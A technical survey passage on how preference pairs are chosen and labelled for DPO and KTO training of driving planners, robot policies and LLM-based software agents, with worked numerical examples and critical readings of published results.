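| A | Follows at a safe distance | 0.90 | 0.958 | 0.3 m | – |
| B | Follows a little faster | 0.95 | 0.979 | 0.8 m | 0.7 m |
| C | Hangs back, mid-lane | 0.50 | 0.792 | 4.0 m | 4.1 m |
| D | Brakes late, fails time to collision | 0.90 | 0.542 | 0.6 m | 0.5 m |
| E | Crosses the right-hand kerb | – | 0 | 0.7 m | 1.0 m |
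| F | Crosses the left-hand kerb | – | 0 | 0.9 m | 0.6 m |
| G | Drives into a field | – | 0 | 6.0 m | 6.2 m |

Within one scene, the combined score that Shang and colleagues use to choose the winner ranks candidates by

$$\log \mathrm{PDMS}-0.1\times(\text{distance from the human path})$$

A scores −0.073 and B scores −0.101, so A wins although B has the higher PDMS. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the code has to replace zero with a small positive number. G then comes last because it is the furthest away.

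| Rule | Pairs in this scene |
|---|---|
| Highest against lowest PDMS | B over E, F or G, which tie |
| Highest against lowest combined score | A over G |
| Highest combined score against the failure nearest the human path | A over E |
| Highest combined score against the failure nearest the winner | A over F |
| Most clearance against the violation nearest the human path | C over E |
| Highest PDMS against all others | B over each of the other six |
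| All pairs with different scores | 18 pairs |
| All pairs at least 0.2 apart | 15 pairs |

A and G differ in almost everything, and a trained planner probably already avoids the field. A and E differ mainly by about a metre of sideways position, so the pair A over E teaches the policy where the road ends. But near misses depend on the score being accurate close to its thresholds. If the map puts the kerb 15 centimetres too far left and E crosses the mapped line by 10 centimetres, E is actually on the road. Its PDMS is still zero, and a minimum score gap does not filter out the mistake, because the scores of A and E differ by 0.958.

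The rule that prefers clearance comes from *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026), which checks candidates only for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. The winner is the candidate that passes both checks and stays furthest from both hazards. The loser is the failing candidate closest to the human path. In this scene the rule favours hanging back, because it ignores progress. The loss also includes ordinary training on the winner, but this does not correct the preference for hanging back, because the winner is C. *NeurRAFT* (2026) also labels pairs by clearance, for a robot arm that has to avoid obstacles, where too much caution usually does less harm than in traffic.

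### Near misses in DriveDPO

Shang and colleagues' DriveDPO directly compares three of these rules. The planner trains for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on a target built from the combined score, then for 10 epochs with DPO at a beta of 0.1. For each scene, the team samples 1,024 trajectories from the current policy. The two near-miss rules, which pick the failure nearest the human path or nearest the winner, accept a loser only if its PDMS is below 0.3.

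A loser must score below 0.3, so most losers hit something or leave the road. A trajectory that does neither but fails the time-to-collision check scores below 0.3 only if its progress is below 0.32 (assuming it passes the comfort check). Candidate D scores 0.542, so it could not be a loser.

The results on NAVSIM's test set of about 12,000 scenes were:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
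|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| DPO, highest against lowest | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| DPO, failure nearest the winner | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| DPO, failure nearest the human path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

According to the paper's table, the two near-miss rules score 0.4 and 0.7 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one. The paper's text gives these gains as 0.9 and 1.2 points, but those are the gains over training without DPO. The improvement over highest-lowest pairing comes mostly from staying on the road and from progress, as one would expect if near misses teach the policy where the road ends. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, so the 0.3-point difference between the two near-miss rules may be chance.

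DPO's share of the gain is also uncertain, because during the DPO stage the planner keeps training on the first stage's target and the loss has an extra KL penalty. The paper does not include a run that continued the first stage for ten more epochs without pairs.

Shang and colleagues used PDMS both to label the pairs and to evaluate the trained policy. The table therefore shows that the policy learned to raise PDMS in new scenes, but not whether the car drives better in ways PDMS does not measure. They acknowledge that PDMS cannot capture every risk. They also tested their method on Bench2Drive, which scores closed-loop driving on 220 short routes in a different simulator.

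| Planner | Driving score | Success rate | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | 62.02 | 30.62% | 166.80 | 26.79 |
| TCP | 59.90 | 30.00% | 76.54 | 18.08 |
| UniAD | 45.81 | 16.36% | 129.21 | 43.58 |
| VAD | 42.35 | 15.00% | 157.94 | 46.01 |

The lead over TCP in success rate is about one route. The method's comfort score was well below those of UniAD and VAD, although it passed 99.9% of the comfort checks on NAVSIM. This table has no version without DPO, so it supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

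### How many candidates to draw

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that at least one is scored wrongly. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sample size on four language models in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, drawing 5 to 200 answers per prompt. They scored the answers with a reward model and evaluated the trained models on a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. When they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, performance fluctuated or declined as the number of answers grew.

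Xiao and colleagues then drew 200 answers and built 21 sets of pairs from seven points in the score distribution. Rejected answers usually worked best when they scored two standard deviations below the mean, rather than at the minimum. For one model, pairing these with answers two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points more than the conventional rule. Pairing answers two standard deviations above the mean with answers one standard deviation above it, a much smaller gap, gave only 34.6%. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the six sets they tracked, which they see as a possible sign of overfitting.

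Their final rule picks the best of all the answers as the winner and the worst of a random five as the loser. With this rule, larger samples did help, up to a point. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but in a normal distribution it lies only 1.2 standard deviations below on average. The result suggests that the loser should be an ordinary mistake, though exactly how far below the mean it falls may not matter much. DriveDPO's near-miss rules similarly pick the loser by distance rather than by lowest score.

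An engineer can also form several pairs from the same candidates. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, generate eight solutions to each mathematics problem, each with a different strategy, and pair the best with each of the other seven. This gives 7 of the 28 possible pairs. They argue that the remaining 21 would only teach the model how to rank inferior strategies.

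In driving, *VL-DPO* (2026) had a vision-language model produce up to 11 comparisons per scene, whereas the human labels gave only three. After imitation training, DPO on the model's comparisons beat DPO on the human pairs (8.01) on a score based on human ratings. Both the labeller and the number of pairs differed, so either could explain the result. Without imitation training, DPO on the model's labels raised this score from 7.29 to 7.44, but the average distance from the recorded path grew from 3.1 to 3.8 metres.

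### Ties and small gaps

Ties, which PDMS produces in large numbers, are usually discarded. *FinTrace* (2026), which trains agents to use financial tools, has a language model judge each pair and drops the pairs judged to be ties. Yu and colleagues drop every scene in which all candidates pass or all fail. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), which trains a generator of difficult traffic scenarios, also drops scenes where every candidate passes. But where every candidate fails, it compares how far the car got and requires a minimum difference.

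A minimum gap also removes near-ties, but a gap in PDMS doesn't always mean the same thing. Requiring a gap of 0.2 discards every pair of clean trajectories whose progress scores differ by less than 0.48. In the one-lane scene, it removes exactly the three pairs in which progress decided the label. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains a model on questions about physical scenes in videos, instead lets only answers with an accuracy of at least 0.9 win and only those below 0.5 lose, so a nearly correct answer never becomes a loser.

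Another option is to keep close pairs and give them a weaker label. If $m$ is the first candidate's implicit reward minus the second's, and $p$ is the probability with which the first should win, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=p$. For a tie, $p$ is 0.5, so the loss is lowest at $m=0$, where the two candidates have the same relative odds as under the reference policy. If the tie is discarded, those odds can drift as other pairs change the shared parameters. A tie between a smooth trajectory and a jagged one is therefore worth keeping if the reference policy already prefers the smooth one.

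For pairs with different scores, Mohsin and colleagues model $p$ as $\sigma$ of the score difference. With PDMS, A should then beat E only 72% of the time. This preference has a large effect, even though it looks far too weak for a trajectory that leaves the road, because DPO divides the score difference by beta. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of A over E grow by a factor of $e^{0.958/0.1}$, or about 14,500. The factor is about 65 for A over D and only 1.2 for B over A. With ordinary labels, all three factors would grow without limit given enough training.

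### Sorting candidates into groups

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, avoid pairs altogether. Their planner, EMPlan, refines 256 trajectories per scene. They keep the 25% closest to the human driver's path and compute a reward for each:

$$R=0.1\log S_{\mathrm{im}}+0.5\log \mathrm{NC}+0.5\log \mathrm{DAC}+\log\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

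$S_{\mathrm{im}}$ measures similarity to the human driver, and the other terms are the components of PDMS. Trajectories with a reward above −0.6 are labelled good, those below −1.0 are labelled bad, and the rest form a reference group. Training uses Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each output. It raises the log-ratios of good trajectories above the reference group's average and pushes those of bad ones below it.

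This uses far more candidates than one pair per scene, but the fixed thresholds introduce errors. With a similarity of 0.05, candidate A would have a reward of −0.34 and be in the good group. Candidate D would have a reward of −0.91 and be in the reference group, which Chen and colleagues describe as safe but suboptimal, although D fails the time-to-collision check. In a difficult scene, even the best available trajectory could be in the bad group, whereas a pair would still mark it as better than the alternatives.

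Fine-tuning raised PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. Chen and colleagues trained with KTO and a supervised loss on the rewards at the same time. They did not test the supervised loss alone, so it is unknown how much the groups contributed. As in DriveDPO, the training labels and the test score both depend on PDMS.

### Random errors in the score

Suppose that each score equals the candidate's true quality plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. If the better candidate's true lead is $\Delta$, the measured lead is normally distributed around $\Delta$ with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$. The label is reversed when the measured lead is negative, which happens with probability

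$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True gap, as a multiple of the noise | Reversed labels |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |

If the two candidates are chosen before scoring, such scoring errors weaken the training signal but do not reverse it, because the better candidate still scores higher most of the time. But if the engineer chooses the candidate with the highest score, that score is usually too high, and the error tends to grow as more candidates are drawn.

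The next table shows this in three situations. In the first, all candidates are equally good. In the second, true quality varies as much as the noise does. In the third, one candidate in 500 exploits a flaw in the score that guarantees it the top position.

| Candidates drawn | Equal quality: overrating of the top one | Varying quality: true lead of the top one over the average | Chance that a candidate with the flaw wins |
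|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 s | 0.8 s | 1% |
| 16 | 1.8 s | 1.2 s | 3% |
| 64 | 2.3 s | 1.7 s | 12% |
| 200 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | 33% |
| 1,024 | 3.2 s | 2.3 s | 87% |

With 1,024 equally good candidates, the highest score is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of the noise and the lowest is too low by as much, so the measured gap is about 6.5 standard deviations. An engineer who took that for the true gap would expect noise to reverse about two labels in a million, but the label is random because the candidates are equally good. Requiring a minimum gap doesn't help here, because picking the highest and lowest scores creates the gap.

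Large samples are still worthwhile if true quality varies and the errors are random. In the second situation, the top candidate's true lead nearly triples as the sample grows from 5 draws to 1,024. Large samples become dangerous when the score has a rare flaw, because a flaw that almost never affects a sample of 5 determines most labels when the sample size is 1,024.

An engineer can deal with random errors by choosing candidates with one set of scores and labelling them with another. If a robot's score depends on chance, the engineer can take the top candidate and the loser from one group of simulated runs and compare them again in a fresh group, so that a lucky error doesn't carry over. A deterministic simulator returns the same error every time, so something else has to change, such as the controller or the other cars' behaviour. Neither method exposes a flaw that both sets of scores share.

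### Training with reversed labels

Vatsa and colleagues accept that some labels are wrong and change the loss to account for them. For each of their five robot tasks, they collected trajectories that showed a preferred behaviour and others that did not, and paired every trajectory in the first group with every one in the second. The obstacle task had 20 trajectories in each group, which gave 400 pairs, and the block-sorting task had 50 in each, which gave 2,500. They then reversed the labels of randomly chosen pairs.

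Their method, RoDiF, treats each comparison as a vote. If $m_i$ is the difference in implicit reward for comparison $i$, the vote is $V_i=\sigma(m_i)$, which is close to 1 when the policy agrees with the label. The loss for $N$ comparisons is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i-(1-\gamma)N\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels. (The full version has a temperature and a scaling factor, both about 1.) The policy has to agree with only a share $1-\gamma$ of the labels, so it can ignore the rest.

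RoDiF's gradient weights each comparison by $V_i(1-V_i)$, multiplied by a factor that all comparisons share. If the policy's margin strongly contradicts a label, with $m_i=-4$, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum. RoDiF gives it 0.02, compared with 0.25 for an undecided pair. Wrong labels therefore have little influence once the policy has learned the general pattern.

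The shared factor fades when the votes reach their target. All votes start at 0.5, so with $\gamma=0.45$ the average vote only needs to rise to 0.55. Some of the method's robustness may therefore come from stopping early, which is also possible with ordinary DPO.

The table shows the share of attempts that followed the preferred behaviour.

| Task | Before training | No reversed labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
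|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

Ordinary DPO did about as well with clean labels but got worse as the share of reversed labels grew. On the obstacle task, the squared loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reached 63%, 47% and 58% at the three noise levels. For the obstacle and pushing tasks, Vatsa and colleagues raised $\gamma$ in line with the noise level they had introduced. An engineer with real data would not know that level. For the other three tasks, they kept $\gamma$ at 0.45.

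Reversing individual pairs is also a mild test of whether a loss tolerates wrong labels. Each trajectory in the obstacle task belongs to 20 pairs, and with 30% of labels reversed at random, only about 2% of trajectories have more wrong labels than right ones. An error in a trajectory's proxy score mislabels many of its pairs at once. If the map error gives candidate E a zero when it should score the same as A, comparing all pairs wrongly labels both C and D as better than E. A better test for such errors is to corrupt the trajectory scores and rebuild the pairs from them.

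## Training software agents from task success and model-judged scores

The rules for building pairs also apply to software agents, which browse websites, call tools or play text games. Unlike a chat model that writes one answer, an agent writes a command, reads the result and repeats until the task ends. Each command changes what the agent sees next, so one early mistake can make the later steps useless. Most tasks give a single score at the end. In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to book restaurant tables on the live OpenTable website. A booking took 13.9 steps on average and received only one score, either 1 or 0.

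The log-ratio of a run is again a sum, now over the tokens the agent wrote, excluding the environment's replies. Agents usually write a line of reasoning before each command. Putta and colleagues include this reasoning in the sum, so the label on a run rewards or penalises the reasoning as well as the commands.

### Pairing successes with failures

The simplest way to build preference pairs uses only the final score of each run. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called ETO. The team first trained a language model with seven billion parameters to imitate expert runs. The agent then attempted each training task once, and the team paired its run with the expert's. They labelled the run with the higher final reward as the winner and dropped ties. They trained the agent on these pairs with the trajectory DPO loss and could then repeat the cycle.

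The tests used WebShop (a simulated shopping site), ScienceWorld (text-based science experiments) and ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). The table gives the average reward on a scale from 0 to 100. The middle column gives results for an agent that imitated both its own successful runs and the expert's.

| Test | Imitation | Imitation with own successes | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
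| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new variations | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

The agent therefore learned something from failures that it did not learn from extra successes, especially on new variations, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water. But the method had to start with a competent agent. When Song and colleagues skipped imitation and paired the untrained model's own runs, its WebShop reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Imitating its own successful runs raised the reward to 48.4, and training on pairs after that raised it to 51.2. Repeating the cycle stopped helping after two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld, the agent did worse after a second round than after imitation alone.

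### Good steps in failed runs

A final score does not show which steps caused the result. Suppose an agent has to buy a blue mug with a lid for at most $20. It finds a suitable mug, but express delivery would take the price over the limit. The table shows one successful run, one failed run and the effect of a single DPO update. Beta is 0.5 and the learning rate is 2, as in the example of the car behind the van. Each history has its own logits.

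| Step | Successful run | Failed run | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the mug | Searches for the mug | None |
| 2 | Opens the product page | Opens the product page | None |
| 3 | Reads the reviews, which don't help | Reads the description, which confirms the lid | Reviews 30% → 50%, description 50% → 30% |
| 4 | Selects blue | Selects blue | 80% → 83% after the reviews, 80% → 77% after the description |
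| 5 | Buys with standard delivery | Buys with express delivery | Standard 70% → 76% in the first history, express 30% → 18% in the second |

The first two steps cancel because the same command follows the same history in both runs. The histories differ by the time the agent selects blue, so that step does not cancel, and the update penalises a correct choice in the failed run. A network that treats the two histories alike would cancel most of this effect. The update also makes the agent less likely to read the description, which was the most careful step in either run. Only the change at step 5 relates to the failure.

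Such errors partly cancel over many pairs. Suppose that reading the description raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Among pairs in which only one run includes this step and only one run succeeds, the run with the step succeeds 60% of the time. With 11 such pairs, there is about a 25% chance that most of the labels favour the run without the step. With 101 pairs, that chance is about 2%.

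This averaging works when both runs come from the same policy, but in ETO one run is always the expert's. If the expert never reads descriptions, the habit of reading them appears only in the agent's runs, which usually lose, and more data makes the error more consistent. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats the agent as if it went wrong from the start.

### Comparing actions from the same state

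Comparing single actions is an obvious refinement, but a poor estimate of their quality can make the agent perform worse. Song and colleagues followed the expert's run up to a chosen step, let the agent take the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. The WebShop reward fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a higher beta brought it back to 62.8, about the same as imitation.

Attributing success or failure to the first difference between two runs does not work well either. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired the actions at which a successful and a failed run of the same task first diverged. In the mug example, that would be step 3, where the useful action would be the rejected one. Of these pairs, 79% came from the first fifth of the run. DPO on them lowered a small model's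 success rate from 82% to 76% in BabyAI, a grid world, and from 90% to 78% in BabaIsAI, a puzzle game with changeable rules.

The team then restored states throughout each successful run, tried other actions and continued each branch to the end. DPO on these branches reached 84% and 94%. A language model with 122 billion parameters finished the branches, while the trained model had 1.7 billion, so an action could count as successful even if the smaller model would have failed after taking it.

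Agent Q uses tree search to estimate the value of actions. On each web page, the agent proposes several actions. The search picks one, favouring actions that have worked before or that it has rarely tried, and the agent continues until the task ends. Each action's estimated value is the average result of the runs that took it. If two actions on the same page differ in value by more than a threshold, they form a pair.

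On OpenTable, Putta and colleagues started from Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

| Agent | Success on OpenTable |
|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6% |
| After imitating 600 of its successful runs | 67.2% |
| After DPO on whole successes and failures | 71.8% |
| After DPO on Agent Q's step pairs | 81.7% |
| Imitation, with search at test time | 84.3% |
| Agent Q, with search at test time | 95.4% |

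The headline result rose from 18.6% to 81.7%, but more than three quarters of that gain came from imitation, before any training on preference pairs. Step pairs beat whole-run pairs by 9.9 points, but by only 0.9 points on WebShop, where runs are half as long. The WebShop margin is uncertain because the paper gives the whole-run result as 40.6% in the text and 37.5% in a figure caption.

Tree search also has to return to earlier pages, and a live website may not let an agent undo a booking or a payment. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) build preference pairs without using the environment. At each state in an expert's run, they sample four next actions from the current agent. They discard any that the software can't parse or that amount to the expert's own action. They then label the expert's action the winner and the most probable remaining action the loser.

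This targets the mistakes that the agent is most likely to make. Each training step takes 1.6 times as much computation as imitation, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs fresh runs. But the rule treats any action that differs from the expert's as wrong. If the expert selects blue and then reads the description, but the agent reads the description first, the agent's action is labelled as worse even though both orders work. The pairs also cover only states that the expert reached, so the agent gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

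### When the pair teaches the format

The winner and loser may also differ in format. One might contain a tool call in plain text and the other in JSON inside tags. If winners usually come from an expert and losers from the agent, the format predicts the label, and DPO can lower its loss by learning to prefer that format rather than the better decision.

Chen and Yuille therefore write both actions of a pair in the same format and vary that format during training. They switch between two layouts for tool calls and sometimes rename the tools, changing the instructions and actions to match. In some examples, they also insert an earlier mistake and its correction into the history. The right decision stays the same in every version.

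The next table compares the results with those of other methods. The StableToolBench tests (tool use) used a two-billion-parameter model, while τ-bench retail (customer service with a simulated user) and Mind2Web (choosing actions on web pages) used a nine-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Imitation | Imitation in several formats | ETO | GRPO | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench | 57.1% | 83.4% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 90.9% |
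| StableToolBench, altered prompts | 52.3% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| τ-bench retail | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| Mind2Web | 45.6% | 52.4% | 56.8% | – | 64.4% |

Removing the varied formats from training reduced accuracy only from 90.9% to 88.0% on the standard StableToolBench prompts, but from 85.5% to 76.6% on altered prompts, which supports the concern about layout. The agent trained with varied formats averaged 86.9% on seven kinds of alteration that were absent from its training.

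The contribution of the pairs is less clear. On StableToolBench, imitation in several formats accounted for 26 of the 34 points gained over plain imitation. The paper gives the accuracy of multi-format imitation on altered prompts as 81.1% in two tables and about 61% in two others, so the pairs added either 4 points or about 25 on those prompts.

After imitation, training on pairs alone lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 72.5%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% only when the loss also included continued imitation of the expert. The paper has no run with the same extra imitation but no pairs, so the gain may come from the imitation alone. The settings give the pairs very little weight. Beta is 0.008 divided by the square root of the action's length, or 0.0016 for 25 tokens. At the start, the imitation term pushes up the probability of the expert's action about 600 times as hard as the DPO term does, or 25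 times if the code averages the imitation loss over tokens.

### Models as judges

When no program can check the result, engineers often use a language model to score it. Putta and colleagues used GPT-4V, which accepts images, to decide whether each OpenTable booking had succeeded. It used the final screen and the list of actions to check the date and time, the party size, the user's details and whether the agent had completed the reservation. The listed criteria do not include the restaurant or the seating preference. The reported success rates appear to come from the same judge, so a booking at the wrong restaurant could have counted as a success in both training and testing.

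Agent Q also has a second judge, which ranks the proposed actions on each page. The final value of an action is

$$Q=\alpha\,Q_{\text{tree}}+(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{rank}}$$

where $Q_{\text{tree}}$ is the average result from the search and $Q_{\text{rank}}$ comes from the judge's ranking. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, and that the top rank counts as 1 and the bottom rank as 0. An action that succeeded in one of two runs and ranks first gets 0.75. An action that succeeded both times but ranks last gets 0.5, so it loses. With only two runs per action, the judge may well be right. But it is the same base model as the agent, so the two probably share many of their mistakes.

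In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a judge to score entire research runs. Their agent searches the web to answer obscure questions, which took a larger model an average of 11.2 tool calls each. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate 33,000 runs that had reached the right answer. The trained model then attempted each new question several times, and a stronger language model scored every run for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. The team paired each of the top two runs with each of the bottom two, giving four pairs per question, and had about 21,000 pairs after removing those with equal scores.

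Unlike a final score of 1 or 0, a judge's score can separate two failed runs and reflect the quality of the research. However, a judge that only reads the run may prefer a convincing report to a correct one. Suppose one run opens a museum's website, finds two conflicting dates and reports the conflict. Another reads only the search results and gives a single date with a confident explanation. The second report looks better unless the judge checks the date. If that report ranks in the top two, it becomes the preferred response in half of that question's pairs.

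To guard against such problems when choosing runs for imitation, Zhou and colleagues compared each answer with a known correct one and used a model to look for invented search results, false claims about tools and faulty reasoning behind a plausible solution. For the preference pairs, they describe only the judge's score, and they do not publish the judge's prompt or compare its rankings with people's. Since their generated questions come with answers, a simple safeguard would be to require the preferred run in each pair to have a correct answer.

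| Benchmark | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

Scores rose on all six benchmarks, which makes it unlikely that the judge's labels were mostly wrong, but each gain was small. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a test of 103 questions, on which DPO's gain would be four more correct answers. In a separate test of context length, the agent scored 56.3 on GAIA with its longest context, 4.8 points above the main result, so a change in set-up or chance can change the score more than DPO did. The team did not try pairs labelled only by whether the answer was correct, a comparison that would have shown whether the judge was worth using.

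Zhou and colleagues chose DPO partly to save money, since 50 steps of reinforcement learning cost them about $350 in search fees. Their figure of zero for the search cost of their own training leaves out the searches needed to generate the runs. Their DPO training handled at most 48,000 tokens per run, compared with 128,000 for imitation training, so the longest research runs were probably cut short or left out.

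### Labels that reward short runs

Long runs are slow and expensive, so some engineers include length in the label. Like EMPlan, *DEPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used KTO, which needs good and bad examples instead of pairs. Good runs had a reward of at least 0.9 on BabyAI or exactly 1 on WebShop, and took fewer than seven steps. Bad runs had a reward between 0.7 and 0.9 and took more than seven. Another model rewrote the reasoning, and the team made sure the good runs used fewer tokens per step.

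These labels combine success, speed and wording. Any run of eight or more steps is labelled bad, so a task that needs at least eight steps can supply only bad examples, however well the agent does it. Checking a product's description before buying can also push an agent over the limit, while an agent that guesses correctly stays under it.

DEPO adds a bonus for brevity to the implicit reward of good runs. The bonus is $\alpha_1$ divided by the average number of tokens per step, plus $\alpha_2$ divided by the number of steps. The table compares imitation, ordinary KTO and DEPO, in that order.

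| Model and task | Success | Steps per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WebShop | 47%, 48%, 50% | 6.4, 9.0, 7.8 | 840, 776, 633 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 44%, 54%, 56% | 6.3, 8.2, 7.7 | 1,014, 886, 726 |
| Llama, BabyAI | 77%, 87%, 88% | 13.1, 10.1, 9.3 | 836, 342, 327 |
| Qwen, BabyAI | 47%, 58%, 75% | 22.5, 22.8, 16.7 | 2,062, 1,199, 893 |

DEPO used fewer tokens than imitation in every comparison, but its runs on WebShop took more steps, even though the labels favoured short runs. The paper's largest improvement in success was a relative gain of 29.3% over KTO on BabyAI, from 58% to 75%. The introduction incorrectly describes this as a gain over imitation.

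The bonus probably explains little of the difference between KTO and DEPO. With both $\alpha$ values at 3, a five-step run with 60 tokens per step gets a bonus of $3/60+3/5=0.65$. KTO multiplies this by a beta of 0.2 and puts the result through a sigmoid. At the start of training, the published formula makes that run's gradient 0.4% smaller, which slightly weakens the push towards a short run. Chen and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so chance could account for some of the gap.

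### Losing other ways to succeed

Even with accurate labels, training can discard useful behaviour. Suppose an agent on a shopping site refines its search 60% of the time, uses a filter 15% of the time and buys the first item 25% of the time. Refining and filtering lead to success, and buying the first item leads to failure. If the pairs only compare refining the search with buying the first item, DPO raises the logit for refining and lowers the logit for buying. After each logit changes by 2, the agent refines its search 96% of the time and uses the filter only 3% of the time, which leaves it almost no alternative if the search box later breaks.

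Ko and colleagues propose Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO), which uses the branches from restored states and also compares successful actions with each other. Ordinary DPO pairs still teach the agent to prefer success to failure. For two successful actions, DDO uses a soft label like the one for near-ties. The target for each successful action is

$$q(j)=\frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_h q_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)^{\alpha}}$$

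where $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy's distribution over the successful actions alone. With $\alpha=1$, they keep their original odds, and with $\alpha=0$, they become equally likely. The team used 0.5. In the shopping example, refining the search starts out four times as likely as the filter, and the target reduces this to twice as likely. Once buying the first item has become rare, the agent refines its search about 67% of the time and filters 33% of the time.

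To measure variety, Ko and colleagues counted the distinct successful routes and divided by the number of attempts.

| Benchmark | Success after imitation, DPO and DDO | Distinct successful routes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 82%, 84%, 92% | 0.49, 0.43, 0.52 |
| BabaIsAI | 90%, 94%, 99% | 0.43, 0.38, 0.47 |
| WebShop | 26%, 26%, 36% | 0.17, 0.12, 0.22 |

DPO reduced variety on all three benchmarks, even where it raised success. Sampling more randomly from the DPO agent raised its average number of routes to 0.39 per attempt, close to DDO's 0.40, but its success rate was 67%, compared with DDO's 76%. Putta and colleagues noticed a similarly narrow strategy in their DPO-trained WebShop agent, which nearly always chose from the first page of results.

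The WebShop evidence is thin because the success rates come from only 50 shopping tasks, and DDO's lead is five of them. The variety scores come from three tasks with 20 attempts each. Ko and colleagues also used BabyAI to test whether variety helps an agent recover from a disruption. They replaced one action in a successful run and let the agent continue. DDO recovered in 75.2% of cases and DPO in 69.7%, but with at most 120 runs per method, this 5.5-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points.

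DDO also depends on restoring a state exactly, and all three benchmarks are text environments that allow this. For agents whose actions are irreversible, Ko and colleagues suggest using a learned simulator or finding similar situations in recorded runs, but they have not tested either.

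## How the loss can move a policy away from both actions in a pair

Several teams found that training on pairs alone made a policy collapse, and that adding ordinary imitation prevented it. Wrong labels are one possible cause, but DPO can also fail when every label is correct. The loss depends only on the difference between the two actions' log-ratios, so it stays the same if both log-ratios fall by 10, which makes both actions about 22,000 times less likely.

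Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They add that a pair's weight in the gradient approaches zero once the gap is large, so the loss then does almost nothing to raise the two probabilities again.

### How a winner loses probability

In the worked example of the car behind the van, each action had its own logit, so the update raised the winner's logit, lowered the loser's and left the others unchanged. In a real network, the actions share parameters. Suppose a planner has a single parameter $w$, and raising $w$ adds to each action's logit in proportion to how hard the car brakes: 0 for keeping speed, 1 for gentle braking, 2 for firm braking and 4 for an emergency stop. The only pair has firm braking as the winner and gentle braking as the loser, and beta is 0.5.

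| Increase in $w$ | Keep speed | Gentle braking (loser) | Firm braking (winner) | Emergency stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 27% | 34% | 31% | 0.576 |
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 61% | 0.474 |
| 2 | <1% | 1% | 5% | 94% | 0.313 |

Training on the pair shifts the planner towards harder braking, and the emergency stop gains the most probability. The preferred action's probability rises briefly and then falls below its starting value, while the loss keeps falling.

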